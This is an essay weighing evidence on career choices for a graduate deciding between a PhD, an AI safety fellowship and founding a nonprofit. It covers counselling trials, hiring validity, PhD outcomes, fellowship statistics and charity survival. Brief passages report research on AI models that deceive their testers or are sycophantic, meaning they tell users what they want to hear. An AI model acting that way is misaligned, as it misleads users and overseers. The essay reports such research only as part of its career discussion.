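| Should I quit my job? | 7 | +5.2 | 0.7 to 9.7 |
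| Should I go back to school? | 13 | 0.0 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Should I start my own business? | 8 | +5.3 | −5.9 to 16.4 |

The confidence interval for starting a business includes effects too large to be possible on a ten-point scale, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether founders end up happier. Going back to school had no detectable effect, though a sizeable one in either direction is still possible. The benefit of quitting a job is statistically significant, but because the coin toss led so few people to quit, small errors in that number would greatly change the estimate.

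Levitt had 13,935 completed surveys after two months but 8,159 after six, partly because the study ended before 3,655 people were due their second one. About 30% of participants had named a friend or relative who could also answer questions, which allowed some checks. In the working paper, Levitt (2016) found that 86% of people returned the two-month survey if their friend said they had followed the coin, compared with 80% if the friend said they hadn't. This difference may account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence. Levitt found no sign that happy people were especially likely to reply after heads, which would have inflated the effect on happiness. But there were too few friends' ratings of participants' happiness to confirm the main estimate, so it still depends on participants' own reports.

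In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release about the article, Levitt recommends that anyone who cannot decide should choose the option that represents a change. This is reasonable advice for someone who has spent a year thinking about leaving a job. Ruth has just finished a degree and all three of her offers are changes, so the rule doesn't help her choose between them. Levitt excluded choices like hers, such as which college to attend, from the analysis of happiness. The participants were also mostly fans of Levitt's popular economics books and podcast who liked the idea of tossing a coin, and Levitt measured their happiness, not how much good they did for others.

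The website also showed each visitor a randomly chosen fact about their decision. Some people thinking of quitting their jobs read that job openings had risen by nearly 70% since 2009, and others read that unemployed people were happier than people who disliked their jobs. Which fact they saw made no significant difference to what they did. Career counsellors offer much more than a single fact, which may be too little to change a decision.

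### What career counselling changes

*Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) combined the results of many studies of career help, including individual counselling, workshops, courses and computer programs. *What is best practice in careers education?* (Healy, 2018) summarises this work for careers advisers. On average, someone who received help had a 60% chance of a better result than someone in a control group, where 50% would mean the help had no effect. If the scores follow a normal distribution, this is a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, which is moderate and similar to what earlier reviews had found.

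Whiston and colleagues also compared programmes that had particular components with programmes that didn't. An influential review by Brown and Ryan Krane in 2000 had picked out five:

- written exercises
- individual feedback
- information about the world of work
- examples set by more competent people
- support from friends and family

Programmes with at least three of these did much better than those with one or two. The 2017 analysis supported the first three. It found larger effects for support from the counsellor, for help in clarifying values and for teaching people how decisions work.

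These findings are only suggestive, because nobody randomly assigned the components to programmes. Counsellors who include written exercises may also be better trained or see their clients more often. According to Healy, repeated sessions work better than a single one, expert help works better than working alone, and groups can do as well as individual sessions. Someone who has one call with an adviser and then reads career guides alone for six months misses much of what seems to help. A few friends who meet every fortnight, criticise each other's written plans and invite someone from the field might do better, and it would cost them very little.

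In most of these studies, a "better result" means that people were surer of their decision, had a clearer sense of their work identity or were better at making career decisions, and rarely that they found a job. The studies sampled in one review, included in a research digest by Britain's Career Development Institute, CDI (2025), tended to show changes in attitude rather than in employment or education. More recently, *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) combined 14 studies with 1,721 participants and looked only at psychological outcomes.

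Many of the newcomers on the forums would benefit from feeling surer. But a counsellor could make Ruth very confident about founding a nonprofit that nobody needs. Help with clarifying her values looks especially relevant to her choice between causes, but none of these studies shows that people with clearer values choose more useful jobs.

### How well anyone can predict performance

Personal fit is hard to judge, and even employers, who have more practice, are not very good at it. Psychologists study this by comparing people's scores on a test or interview with a measure of their job performance, usually a supervisor's rating. This validation research shows which scores go with good performance, but because it isn't a randomised trial, it doesn't show what would happen if a person trained to score higher.

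The result is a correlation, which is 0 if the score doesn't help predict performance and 1 if it predicts performance perfectly. For more than twenty years, most people in the field relied on a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which put both ability tests and work samples (tests in which applicants do part of the job) above 0.5. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that many of these figures were too high.

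The mistake was in a correction for range restriction. If a company hires only people who did well on a test, its staff have fairly similar scores, and the test seems to predict performance less well than among all the applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. When a company hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores falls to about 60% of what it was, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds. But in about 80% of the studies, researchers had given the test to existing staff whom the company had chosen in some other way. In that case the spread usually falls by less than a tenth, so there is little to correct. Earlier researchers had applied the large correction to both kinds of study.

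*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the old and new figures side by side. The last column of the table below converts each new figure into the chance that the higher-scoring of two applicants is also the better worker. The conversion assumes that scores and performance are normally distributed.

| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
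|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every applicant the same planned questions and scores the answers the same way. Even this method picks the better of two people less than two-thirds of the time. The figure for ability tests may still be too high, because a later analysis of 113 studies from this century put it at 0.23.

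The correlations vary widely around these averages, with structured interviews ranging from about 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80% of settings, presumably in part because some employers design their interviews much more carefully than others. Oh, Le and Roth disputed the revision, arguing that range restriction can matter even in studies of existing staff. Sackett and colleagues agreed that it can, but only if the company had hired very selectively using something that closely resembled the new test, which they thought was rare.

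Suppose Ruth scores better than 90% of applicants in a typical structured interview for a research job. Her best guess should be that she would perform at around the 70th percentile of those applicants. Her chance of performing in the top tenth rises from 10% to about 21%. This matters for the argument that people should look for jobs in which they would be exceptional, because exceptional performance is still unlikely after a good interview result.

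People whom employers have turned down should take comfort from the same figures. An employer learns only a little from an unstructured interview about who would do the job well, so someone with a handful of rejections has learned that the jobs are competitive, but little about how good they would have been at them.

Ruth can predict her performance more accurately by doing several tests instead of one. Suppose she completes three different tasks from the same job, and scores on each have a correlation of 0.33 with performance and 0.3 with scores on each of the others. The average of her three scores would then have a correlation of about 0.45 with performance, slightly better than a good interview. So if she is testing her fit for committee work, she would learn more from writing a memo, a set of hearing questions and a briefing for an impatient aide than from writing three similar memos.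 She should also ask someone else to score them, since these studies measure the accuracy of tests that employers score, not of people's opinions of themselves.

Work samples and knowledge tests suit people who already have the skills, and Sackett and colleagues warn that these tests don't generally apply when people learn the job after being hired. The researchers also couldn't tell whether structured interviews work equally well for inexperienced applicants. General ability remains the best available predictor of performance where the main task is learning, as in higher education or long training, although nobody has yet checked the figures behind this for the same mistake. Ruth's record in difficult courses may therefore be more informative for the PhD than for the fellowship. Her interest in the subject is a less reliable guide. The correlation between interests and performance averages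 0.24, but it varies so much between studies that in some settings it is about zero or slightly negative.

### Trials of advice for doing good

Ordinary careers counselling aims to help the person who receives it. Two experiments by Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to work on animal welfare, come closest to testing advice on helping others. The organisation's *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes both. Animal Advocacy Careers published its plans in advance, randomly offered the service to about half of the applicants and sent the others an apology.

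One trial tested a one-hour advising call similar in style to those given by 80,000 Hours. Of 134 applicants, 68 received an invitation and 62 had the call. The other trial tested an online course lasting about nine weeks. Of its 321 applicants, 161 received an invitation, but only 42 finished the course. Six months after people applied, the organisation asked both groups about their attitudes, career plans and other signs of progress.

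People who were invited generally reported more progress, though their attitudes had hardly changed. Animal Advocacy Careers took this as tentative evidence that both services work. It guessed that a call does slightly more for each person, but that the course is slightly better value because it took about 30% as much staff time per applicant. The research organisation Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data with different methods and found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant.

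The trial of calls was probably too small to reliably detect the average effect of career counselling, which is about 0.36 standard deviations. With 134 people and no dropouts, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.48. The course trial could have detected an effect of about 0.31 if everyone had answered the survey, but many people did not.

The missing answers also create a bias. A commenter who had helped with the study pointed out that more people dropped out of the control groups than out of the groups offered a service. If the people who stayed in the control groups differed from those who left, for example in their commitment to animal advocacy, the groups were no longer comparable. The commenter thought that even the cautious conclusions were too confident. A comparison of people's jobs on LinkedIn, made between 7.5 and 13 months after they applied, was more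 promising because it didn't depend on survey answers. The organisation also found those results encouraging, but admitted that it had to make subjective judgements about the jobs and that most people had not had time to act on a new plan.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) has since tried to measure the outcome it ultimately cares about by counting job placements in units adjusted for their importance and for what would have happened anyway. One unit is roughly as valuable as creating an additional top candidate who takes an average job at an effective animal charity. By late 2022 it credited the course with five units, based mainly on interviews with people who had found jobs. This is a better measure than confidence or satisfaction, but it relies on people knowing what they would have done without the course. Using a randomised control group could provide more direct evidence of this.

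When the trials came out, a behavioural researcher said they knew of no earlier experiments on encouraging people to choose careers that help others. The trials' author had also looked and found none. The trials provide little evidence about Ruth's options, since both were about animal advocacy and neither followed people long enough to see what they achieved.

### A trial that could help people like Ruth

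An adviser can randomly offer help or money to people who are undecided, even though nobody can randomly assign people to do a PhD or found a nonprofit. For example, an advising service with twice as many suitable applicants as places could admit the outstanding applicants, reject the clearly unsuitable ones and choose among the rest by lottery. The winners would get four sessions with individual feedback over three months, and a grant for a two-week test of the path they are considering.

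The main outcome should be something researchers can observe without a survey, such as whether a person is working full-time on catastrophic risk two years later. Assessors who don't know which group a person was in should judge whether each job counts. Researchers could also collect work samples from participants who agree, and ask specialists to score them blind. They should also ask participants about regret and wellbeing, because a programme that moves people into jobs they hate will probably not keep them there.

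If 20% of the control group would have such a job after two years and the programme raises this to 30%, a trial needs about 290 people in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. If the programme raises it only to 25%, the trial needs about 1,090 in each. An adviser as large as 80,000 Hours could run a trial of that size, and a group of university societies could run the smaller one if they pooled their applicants.

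Comparing the lottery's winners with its losers could still mislead, because the programme may only change who gets the jobs. Suppose 100 people join the programme, another 100 form the control group, and there are only 20 jobs, of which 14 go to the programme group and 6 to the control group. The programme would seem to have more than doubled people's chances, even if employers would have filled all 20 jobs from the same 200 people without it. To find out whether the programme adds anything, researchers could offer it at randomly chosen universities and compare whole universities, although people from different universities also compete for the same jobs. They could also ask employers how much better, if at all, the best new applicant was than the runner-up.

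A trial on founding could offer randomly chosen people training, a small grant or regular contact with experienced founders. The number of new organisations would be a poor measure of success. A course could easily double it by encouraging people with weak ideas, and it would fall if meeting former founders persuaded someone to drop a plan that would have failed, even though that is a good result. A useful trial would record how many organisations still had users and funding after two or three years, and what happened to people who decided not to found one. It would also need more people than a trial of advising. If 2% of the control group would found an organisation that lasts, and training doubles that to 4%, detecting the difference takes over 1,100 people in each group.

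A trial that recruited people through 2027 would have its two-year results at the end of 2029, well after Ruth has to answer her three offers. It could help people now starting their degrees, if the jobs it studied still exist by then.

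## What becomes of graduate students and research fellows

Nobody has run such a trial yet, so Ruth has to rely on records of people who have already chosen. The records show what happened to those people, but not what they would have done otherwise. Universities and fellowships also select from a large pool of able applicants, many of whom would have done well anywhere.

### How doctorates turn out

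The best-known figures on PhD completion in North America are old. The Council of Graduate Schools, an association of universities, followed students who had started in the early 1990s and found that about 57% had a PhD ten years later. In computer science, only about 41% did. Ruth guessed that her own chance of success was 60%. That may still be reasonable, because some computer science students of that generation probably left for jobs in the internet boom, and leaving for that reason wasn't really a failure. AI companies could tempt her away too.

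A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending mostly on the country. In 2021 AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, held a panel of four doctoral students. One had liked the idea of a British PhD partly because it was shorter than an American one, but halfway through thought it was much too short and was trying to make it last longer.

Satinsky and colleagues (2021) pooled surveys from many universities and estimated that about 24% of doctoral students had significant symptoms of depression and 17% had significant symptoms of anxiety. Unhappy students may be more likely to answer such surveys, though, and some would have been depressed in any job. Bergvall and colleagues (2024) avoided much of these problems by using Swedish prescription records. They found that by the fifth year, doctoral students were about 40% more likely to receive psychiatric medication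 than in the year before they started. Most Swedish doctoral students earn a salary, so poverty probably doesn't explain much of the increase.

According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024, about 71% of people who finished a PhD in AI in North America in 2022 went into industry and 20% into academia. In 2011, about 41% went into each. These figures don't separate safety research from other work, so they don't show how many graduates went on to reduce any catastrophic risk.

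### The argument for a PhD

Adam Gleave, who did a PhD at Berkeley and founded the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks too few people in the field do PhDs. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, which he wrote with Ortega and McGowan, is for people who want to become research leads. A research lead comes up with new lines of research, decides which are worth pursuing and eventually supervises others who work on them. Gleave doesn't recommend a PhD for most other jobs. Someone who wants to become an excellent experimenter, for instance, will learn faster as an engineer on a strong team.

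Gleave's main argument is that a good supervisor gives feedback much faster than testing ideas does. Testing a research idea can take six months, so a person working alone might find out how ten ideas turn out in five years. A good supervisor can often tell within a week whether an idea looks promising, and explain why. A student who proposes an idea every week could hear more than 200 of these judgements in the same five years. The student learns to predict them and eventually starts to disagree with them for good reasons. The feedback is worth little if the supervisor's judgement is poor, so Gleave thinks it matters enormously where a student goes.

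Independent researchers can choose their own topics but have no mentor by default, and Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. Employees can learn from colleagues, but their managers often choose their research questions. Doctoral students get three to five years of fairly secure funding. A hands-off supervisor may let them work on almost any topic, though some students waste this freedom on safe, minor papers.

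Gleave concedes that a PhD teaches students to predict whether an experiment will work but does little to teach them to judge whether the result would matter for safety. They have to learn that from other people, for example by spending time at a safety organisation. Gleave also accepts that becoming a research lead takes about five years and looks unattractive to anyone who expects AI to transform the world before then.

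### The argument for leaving, or not starting

A researcher who quit a PhD on AI safety in Germany argues the opposite, saying that most academic papers never affect anything. In the researcher's view, people at a company can put their solutions straight into its models and hear about urgent problems as they arise. Academics may invent a problem, convince themselves that it is important and work on it for years. The researcher was also unhappy and unproductive during the PhD, and had often dropped experiments for lack of computing power.

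The former student called the shortage of computing power a medium-sized problem. Academics can show that an idea works on a small model, but then somebody with a larger budget has to like the result enough to try it at scale. Work that requires training the largest models is mostly out of reach. Studying the inner workings of small models, building tests and trying to make existing models misbehave are all much cheaper, so the objection applies strongly to some thesis topics and hardly at all to others. If Ruth wanted to test whether released models give useful answers about pathogens, she would need some biologists and paid access to the models, but probably not a large cluster of chips.

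Both sides consider feedback essential, and they differ more over the supervisor's expertise than over how quickly a PhD provides feedback. The former student complains of working alone with perhaps one supervisor meeting a week, but that is twice the minimum Gleave recommends. Gleave assumes a leading researcher who knows the subject, whereas the former student describes a supervisor who may not be an expert in the student's area. Ruth can find out which kind she would have by talking to the supervisor's current students, as Gleave recommends.

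They also give different impressions of whether the degree is necessary. Gleave says that most research leads at AI companies seem to have PhDs. The former student notes that the heads of the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic, which study how models work internally, have no graduate degree. Both can be right, but Ruth would need to know what share of people on each route became research leads, and neither gives that figure.

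The two sides disagree about whether academic papers change what companies do. Someone could check by asking companies which of a sample of university safety papers they had used, but both sides rely on their own experience. They agree about mental health. Gleave calls graduate students' mental health notoriously bad, and suspects that independent researchers and the staff of some nonprofits may be no better off.

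Much of the rest depends on the person. Gleave enjoyed the PhD and went on to lead an organisation, while the former student was miserable and says that leaving turned out great. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* was written by a research lead with a doctorate in pure mathematics, who used to think a PhD was generally a bad idea for someone who wanted to do good, but now thinks the answer is unclear and depends on many personal factors. The writer is more confident that people spend too long preparing. Someone who wants to do research can usually start on a small open problem straight away and learn whatever it requires.

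Before starting, the former student had resolved to reconsider the PhD after a while and leave if it wasn't working, which made quitting easier. Ruth could make the same plan. The former student also gives a reason to do a doctorate that Gleave leaves out. A safety organisation that loses one applicant will probably hire another who cares about safety, but a university might give the place to someone with no interest in it. By that reasoning, Ruth's counterfactual impact could be greater at the university, provided she works on safety there.

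### Credentials

Large organisations reward degrees more than small ones do. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) attributes this to how well employers can assess an applicant's work themselves. A small research group can judge an applicant's code by reading it, but a government agency may have nobody who can, so it relies on the university's judgement. A PhD is also essential for becoming a professor and running a safety group at a university.

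The same post recommends applying even when unsure. An application costs about $80 and takes between a few days and a few weeks of work, and the applicant then has most of a year to decide. One commenter added that people from abroad have another reason to apply, because graduate study is among the easiest ways to get long-term permission to work in the United States.

A policy master's degree offers some of the same credibility in a year or two. In the earlier model of waiting, at a hazard of 0.2, a two-year degree would have to make Ruth about 1.5 times as productive to justify the delay, even if she contributed nothing while studying, compared with 2.2 times for the PhD. But the former programmer in Canada took such a degree and got no interviews for government jobs. The degree presumably helps most where an employer already has a vacancy and uses degrees to sort the applicants. Ruth has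 an offer from a legislative committee without having a master's, so she would do better to take one later, if she finds that officials without one don't get promoted.

### Getting into a fellowship

MATS, the largest fellowship in AI safety, lasts twelve weeks and runs in Berkeley and London. It had taken 446 fellows by early 2026. According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round and about 120 of them, roughly one in eighteen, received offers.

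Other programmes vary widely in selectivity and format. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring routes, gives acceptance rates of 3% to 10% for selective full-time fellowships and closer to 20% for remote part-time ones. Anthropic's fellowship took about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. LASR Labs in London, which has 12 to 16 places, puts fellows into small teams for 13 weeks to take a project from first idea to paper. It pays them £15,000 and provides food and an office.

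For early 2027, MATS offers fellows $6,400 a month, housing, meals and travel, plus up to $16,000 a month in computing power for technical projects. Over twelve weeks, the stipend and a full computing budget come to about $60,000 per fellow, not counting housing or staff. The computing budget also weakens the former doctoral student's complaint about computing power, at least for people who can get into MATS.

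A rejection from one of these programmes is weak evidence about ability. MATS checked how well applications had predicted the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. In three rounds, everything in the application together accounted for about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a timed coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings. This is probably partly because most fellows had done well on the test, so their scores varied little. Even so, MATS's analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

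In December 2026, Garg published *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, a study of the public lists of projects and mentors from four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp). Mentors propose projects they think deserve a newcomer's time, so Garg labelled each entry by research theme to see which questions the field thought worth pursuing. Garg had been applying for AI safety positions for some months, mostly without success, and had read many of these lists.

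Ruth could do a small version of this in an afternoon by counting the mentors who want to supervise tests for dangerous biological knowledge. If she found none, she would still have to ask a mentor why. The topic might be neglected, too sensitive for a beginner, or one that mentors had tried and given up on. The lists also show only what mentors want to supervise now, but she would be looking for a job a year later.

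In *Where do AI safety fellows go*, Clay looked at 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships and found that 11.1% had done another fellowship afterwards. The share was 20.2% among fellows of ERA, a programme in Cambridge, and 6.9% for MATS. Clay thought doing further fellowships didn't seem very efficient. A commenter compared it to undergraduates doing several internships. That comparison seems fair for a second fellowship, but less so for a fourth.

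People with their own plan can apply for funding instead of a place in a programme. BlueDot, which also runs introductory courses, offers *Career Transition Grants* of $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving full-time into work on AI safety or biosecurity. It has awarded $5.6 million in 89 grants, an average of about $63,000. Applicants must show that they have already started, through research, writing or something comparable, and recipients send short weekly progress reports. BlueDot generally won't pay for a master's or a PhD, because it doesn't think either is the most direct route for most people. It doesn't say how often the grants have led to a job.

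Fellows who wanted to set their own research direction used to have poor options after their fellowship. One experienced research lead, commenting on the post by Gleave and colleagues, found it hard to encourage others to become research leads when funders favoured narrow topics and grants lasted only a year. In 2026, MATS announced that it had created a residency for up to 30 people a year. Cleverhack lists the residency's salaries as $155,000 to $285,000 for 6 to 24 months of largely independent work. The residency can take only a small number of people, but it is close to the alternative to a PhD that Gleave hoped someone would build.

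### What alumni figures measure

Fellowships usually advertise themselves by the share of former fellows who work in the field.

| Programme | What it reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | About 80% work directly in AI safety or security | No comparison group |
| LASR Labs | 90% have gone on to work in AI safety or security | Appears only in recruitment posts |
| Talos, a European policy fellowship | 70% (58 of 83) | Appears only in an appeal for donations |
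| BlueDot's courses | 25% get "impactful roles" within six months | No definition of such a role and no total |

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined how 17 programmes evaluate themselves. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, found that none had published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part, and only two had published the response rates of the surveys behind their results. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

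In a 2024 survey by MATS, 78% of the 72 alumni who replied were working on alignment, some of them as independent researchers. Only 46% of alumni replied, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Clay's profiles also suggest that around 80% of alumni across the nine fellowships work in AI safety. However, Clay judged quickly and by eye who counted, and estimates that the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. Clay found the profiles on LinkedIn, where people who have left the field may be less likely to mention a fellowship.

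Even a perfect survey would not solve the main problem, which is selection. Suppose that 80 of 100 fellows work in AI safety two years later. If 65 of them would have done so anyway, the fellowship changed 15 careers. The 80% figure would be the same if it had changed 5 or 60. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and thinks that people this motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but they might also have been willing to work unpaid because they expected the fellowship to make a large difference to them.

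Even if 15 fellows changed careers, the field would not necessarily have gained 15 people, since some of them presumably took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that had come close to checking this with employers.

Ryan Kidd, who works at MATS, replied in the comments that the main aim is to get strong people into the field sooner, whether or not they would have arrived eventually. In MATS's earlier survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Kidd also quoted Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. One such organisation could be worth more than dozens of ordinary job placements, though even a founder can only make an informed guess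 about what would have happened without the programme.

Kidd objected to admitting one round of strong applicants by lottery because mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and a worse match could waste their time when there may be only a few years left. Thomas-Walters had proposed a less disruptive comparison between applicants just above the admission line and those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike because the scores are so noisy. MATS already has the scores, and anyone can look up most applicants' later jobs.

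MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, a small but workable number for a comparison. If it compared 60 people on each side of the admission cutoff, and about half of them ended up in the field, it could reliably detect a difference of about 25 percentage points. Combining four rounds would let it detect a difference of about 13 points. The comparison would have to account for anyone on the waiting list who later got a place.

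A recruiter for another programme, ML4Good, made the better objection that the top three participants in a group of fifteen may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that nobody just below the admission cutoff resembles them. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help. This seems right, but a fellowship could still change what an exceptional person does in the field, as Hobbhahn believes it did. A funder could therefore use the near-miss comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, but it would be less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. ML4Good published an impact assessment soon afterwards and said it would aim to include a comparison group next time.

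How a fellowship benefits its fellows matters more to an applicant than how many of them stay in the field. In a 2025 survey by MATS, alumni most often named better research or technical skills as a benefit (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). Fellows keep their skills however many others complete the programme, but the line on their CV loses value as more people have it. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that research programmes may produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 alone, so past placement rates probably overstate the prospects of someone who starts in 2027.

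### Research jobs at AI companies

Many fellows hope to join the safety team of a company that builds the most powerful models. The former doctoral student's complaints about universities are reasons to join one, since researchers there can study unreleased models, have far more computing power and see whether the company adopts their ideas. They don't always need a doctorate. One student on the 2021 panel knew people who had joined DeepMind's safety team with a master's or even a bachelor's degree.

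The usual objection is that this work speeds up AI development. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model easier to sell. People in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has been good for safety overall. It made models better behaved but also helped turn them into popular products. A company with a respected safety team may also find it easier to recruit, raise money and reassure politicians. Individual researchers can contribute to these effects without intending to.

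In reply, a defender of MATS on LessWrong supposed, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people work on making AI more capable and 1,000 on making it safe. If a programme sent 500 people into each group, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1. The defender considered this split pessimistic, and only one of the 72 alumni in the 2024 survey reported working on capabilities.

A better ratio doesn't by itself show that the world is safer, because the first 500 people still bring the danger closer. Suppose a group's progress grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each 1% increase in people adds about the same amount of progress. The safety group's progress then rises by ln(1.5), or 0.41, and the capabilities group's by ln(1.05), or 0.05. The programme would do harm overall only if a given percentage increase in capabilities work did more than eight times as much harm as the same increase in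 safety work did good.

Some critics would put the ratio above eight, and could reasonably do so if they think that the companies' safety research achieves very little or that only a halt is likely to work. Headcount is also a crude measure, since one person who finds a much cheaper way to train models could have more effect than hundreds of colleagues. The reply is most convincing for research that the company couldn't use to improve its products, such as looking for signs that a model is deceiving its testers. It doesn't justify a job spent making models more capable, unless that job leads to better work.

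Before accepting, an applicant could ask what the team has published, whether it has ever delayed a release, and whether staff can move to other teams when priorities change. They could also consider how they would leave. Gleave warns that going from a company salary to a doctoral stipend feels like a massive pay cut, though starting on the stipend straight after an undergraduate degree feels like getting richer. Living on a fairly strict budget from the first month would help someone keep the option of a doctorate open.

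### Which research skills keep their value

Whichever route Ruth takes, AI will do more of the work by the time she is experienced. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

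The agents had a great advantage because they could measure each failure. They could try a method, see whether the number went down and try another. Much of a junior researcher's work is like this. In Gleave's plan for a PhD, the student spends the first year or two learning to run experiments, often on other people's ideas, and AI agents are learning this part of the work fastest.

AI has been much worse at choosing what to work on. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

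With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would agree with the experts on about 46, give or take five. Agreement on 60%, or about 55 pairs, is therefore only weak evidence of any judgement, and a score slightly below half could be bad luck. The test is too small to show whether models are getting better or worse at this. It does suggest a real gap between the models and people, since the people's 77% would be about 71 pairs. Even the people disagreed with the labels almost a quarter of the time, so expert judgement of research proposals is also rather unreliable.

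These results support Gleave's emphasis on generating and evaluating ideas, with one exception. TASTE is about judging which safety proposals are worth pursuing, which Gleave says a PhD does little to teach. A student would have to learn this from a supervisor who does safety research or from safety researchers outside the department. Experimental skill will still be useful, because someone who has never run an experiment will find it hard to notice when an AI agent has run a bad one. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that automation was raising the standard people had to meet to contribute.

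AI agents could also make judgement quicker to learn. If they cut the time needed to test an idea from six months to two weeks, Ruth could test well over a hundred of her own ideas during a doctorate instead of ten. She could start practising before she enrols by asking the group which experiments it plans to run, writing down which ones she expects to work and why, and comparing her predictions with the results a few months later.

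## What becomes of founders and their organisations

Ruth could also start the nonprofit straight away. She guessed its chance of success at 10% without looking at how new organisations usually fare. By far the largest records cover ordinary businesses, so she might begin with those.

### Survival, growth and age

Axios (2025), using federal data, reports that 51.6% of American businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 survived five years. About 35% of an earlier group survived ten years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024). If the two groups are comparable, a business that survives five years has about a two-in-three chance of surviving ten.

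Survival is a poor measure of what Ruth cares about, though. A café succeeds if it pays its owner's rent for ten years, but a nonprofit that spends ten years writing tests nobody uses has only wasted more money than one that closed after two.

Data on the few firms that grow very fast may be more relevant. *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (Azoulay, Jones and colleagues, 2020) linked American records on firms, workers and owners, and found that the founders of the fastest-growing one in 1,000 new firms were 45 on average when they started. The pattern was similar in high-technology industries and in places known for start-ups. Founders who had worked in the same industry before were much more likely to succeed.

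This doesn't show that Ruth would do better by waiting 22 years. The average founder who hires anyone is about 42, so the figure of 45 mostly reflects that people tend to start companies in middle age, whether or not the companies do well. A founder of 45 may also have savings, many contacts and experience from two failed companies, and someone who leaves a good career to found a company has probably rejected many weaker ideas first. These advantages could explain the remaining gap, but Ruth would gain none of them by spending two decades in an unrelated job.

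Waiting also risks missing the window for influencing events, which the business data don't account for. In the earlier model, if the window has a 5% chance of closing each year, there is about a one in three chance that it will still be open when Ruth is 45. If the annual chance of closing is 20%, that falls to about 1%.

The finding about industry experience is more useful to her, because she could get some within two or three years or look for a co-founder who has it. Someone who has run safety tests inside an AI company would know which results lead the company to change anything. This finding is also a correlation, and people who stay in an industry are often those who are good at it, but it is easy to believe that the experience itself helps.

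### A charity incubator's record

The best-documented group of founders in effective altruism went through Charity Entrepreneurship, a London incubator now called Ambitious Impact. Its researchers look for cheap and effective ways to help people or animals. It then recruits founders, spends about eight weeks training them and matching them with co-founders and an idea, and introduces them to donors.

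Charity Entrepreneurship accepts few of its applicants. In 2019, it had 145 applicants, accepted 17 and ended up with 13 participants. In the year to March 2025, it sorted through thousands of applications for the 10 to 20 places on each of its programmes, according to its annual report (Charity Entrepreneurship, 2025). It launched nine charities that year.

In Coefficient Giving's *How One Incubator Has Helped Launch 50 High-Impact Nonprofits* (2026), the incubator's chief executive, Samantha Kagel, says that about 25% of its organisations shut down in their first two years. The interviewer describes more than 50 as still active, which is hard to reconcile with that rate. The 2025 annual report describes nine charities as almost 20% of those launched, which implies a total of just under 50 at the time, so "more than 50" is almost certainly the number ever launched.

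If American businesses closed at a constant rate, about 23% would close within two years, but they close somewhat faster at first. The incubator's charities therefore fail about as often as ordinary businesses, despite careful selection and donors ready to fund them after the programme. Kagel thinks the closure rate could be higher, because closing frees money and people for something better, and that the real failures are organisations that have "middling impact for too long".

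Some of the charities have grown a great deal. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which started in 2020, now works with governments in over 40 countries to get lead out of paint and other products. Nine of the charities have won funding from GiveWell, a charity evaluator with high standards. A co-founder who ran the incubator for about seven years estimated in 2025 that a third of its charities come to lead their fields, compared with perhaps a tenth of those that others in the movement start. Ruth also guessed a tenth. The co-founder's estimate is a rough judgement by an interested party, who admitted that some funders prefer the incubator's charities to identical ones from elsewhere. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Track Record* lists launches and successes but gives no totals for closures or mergers.

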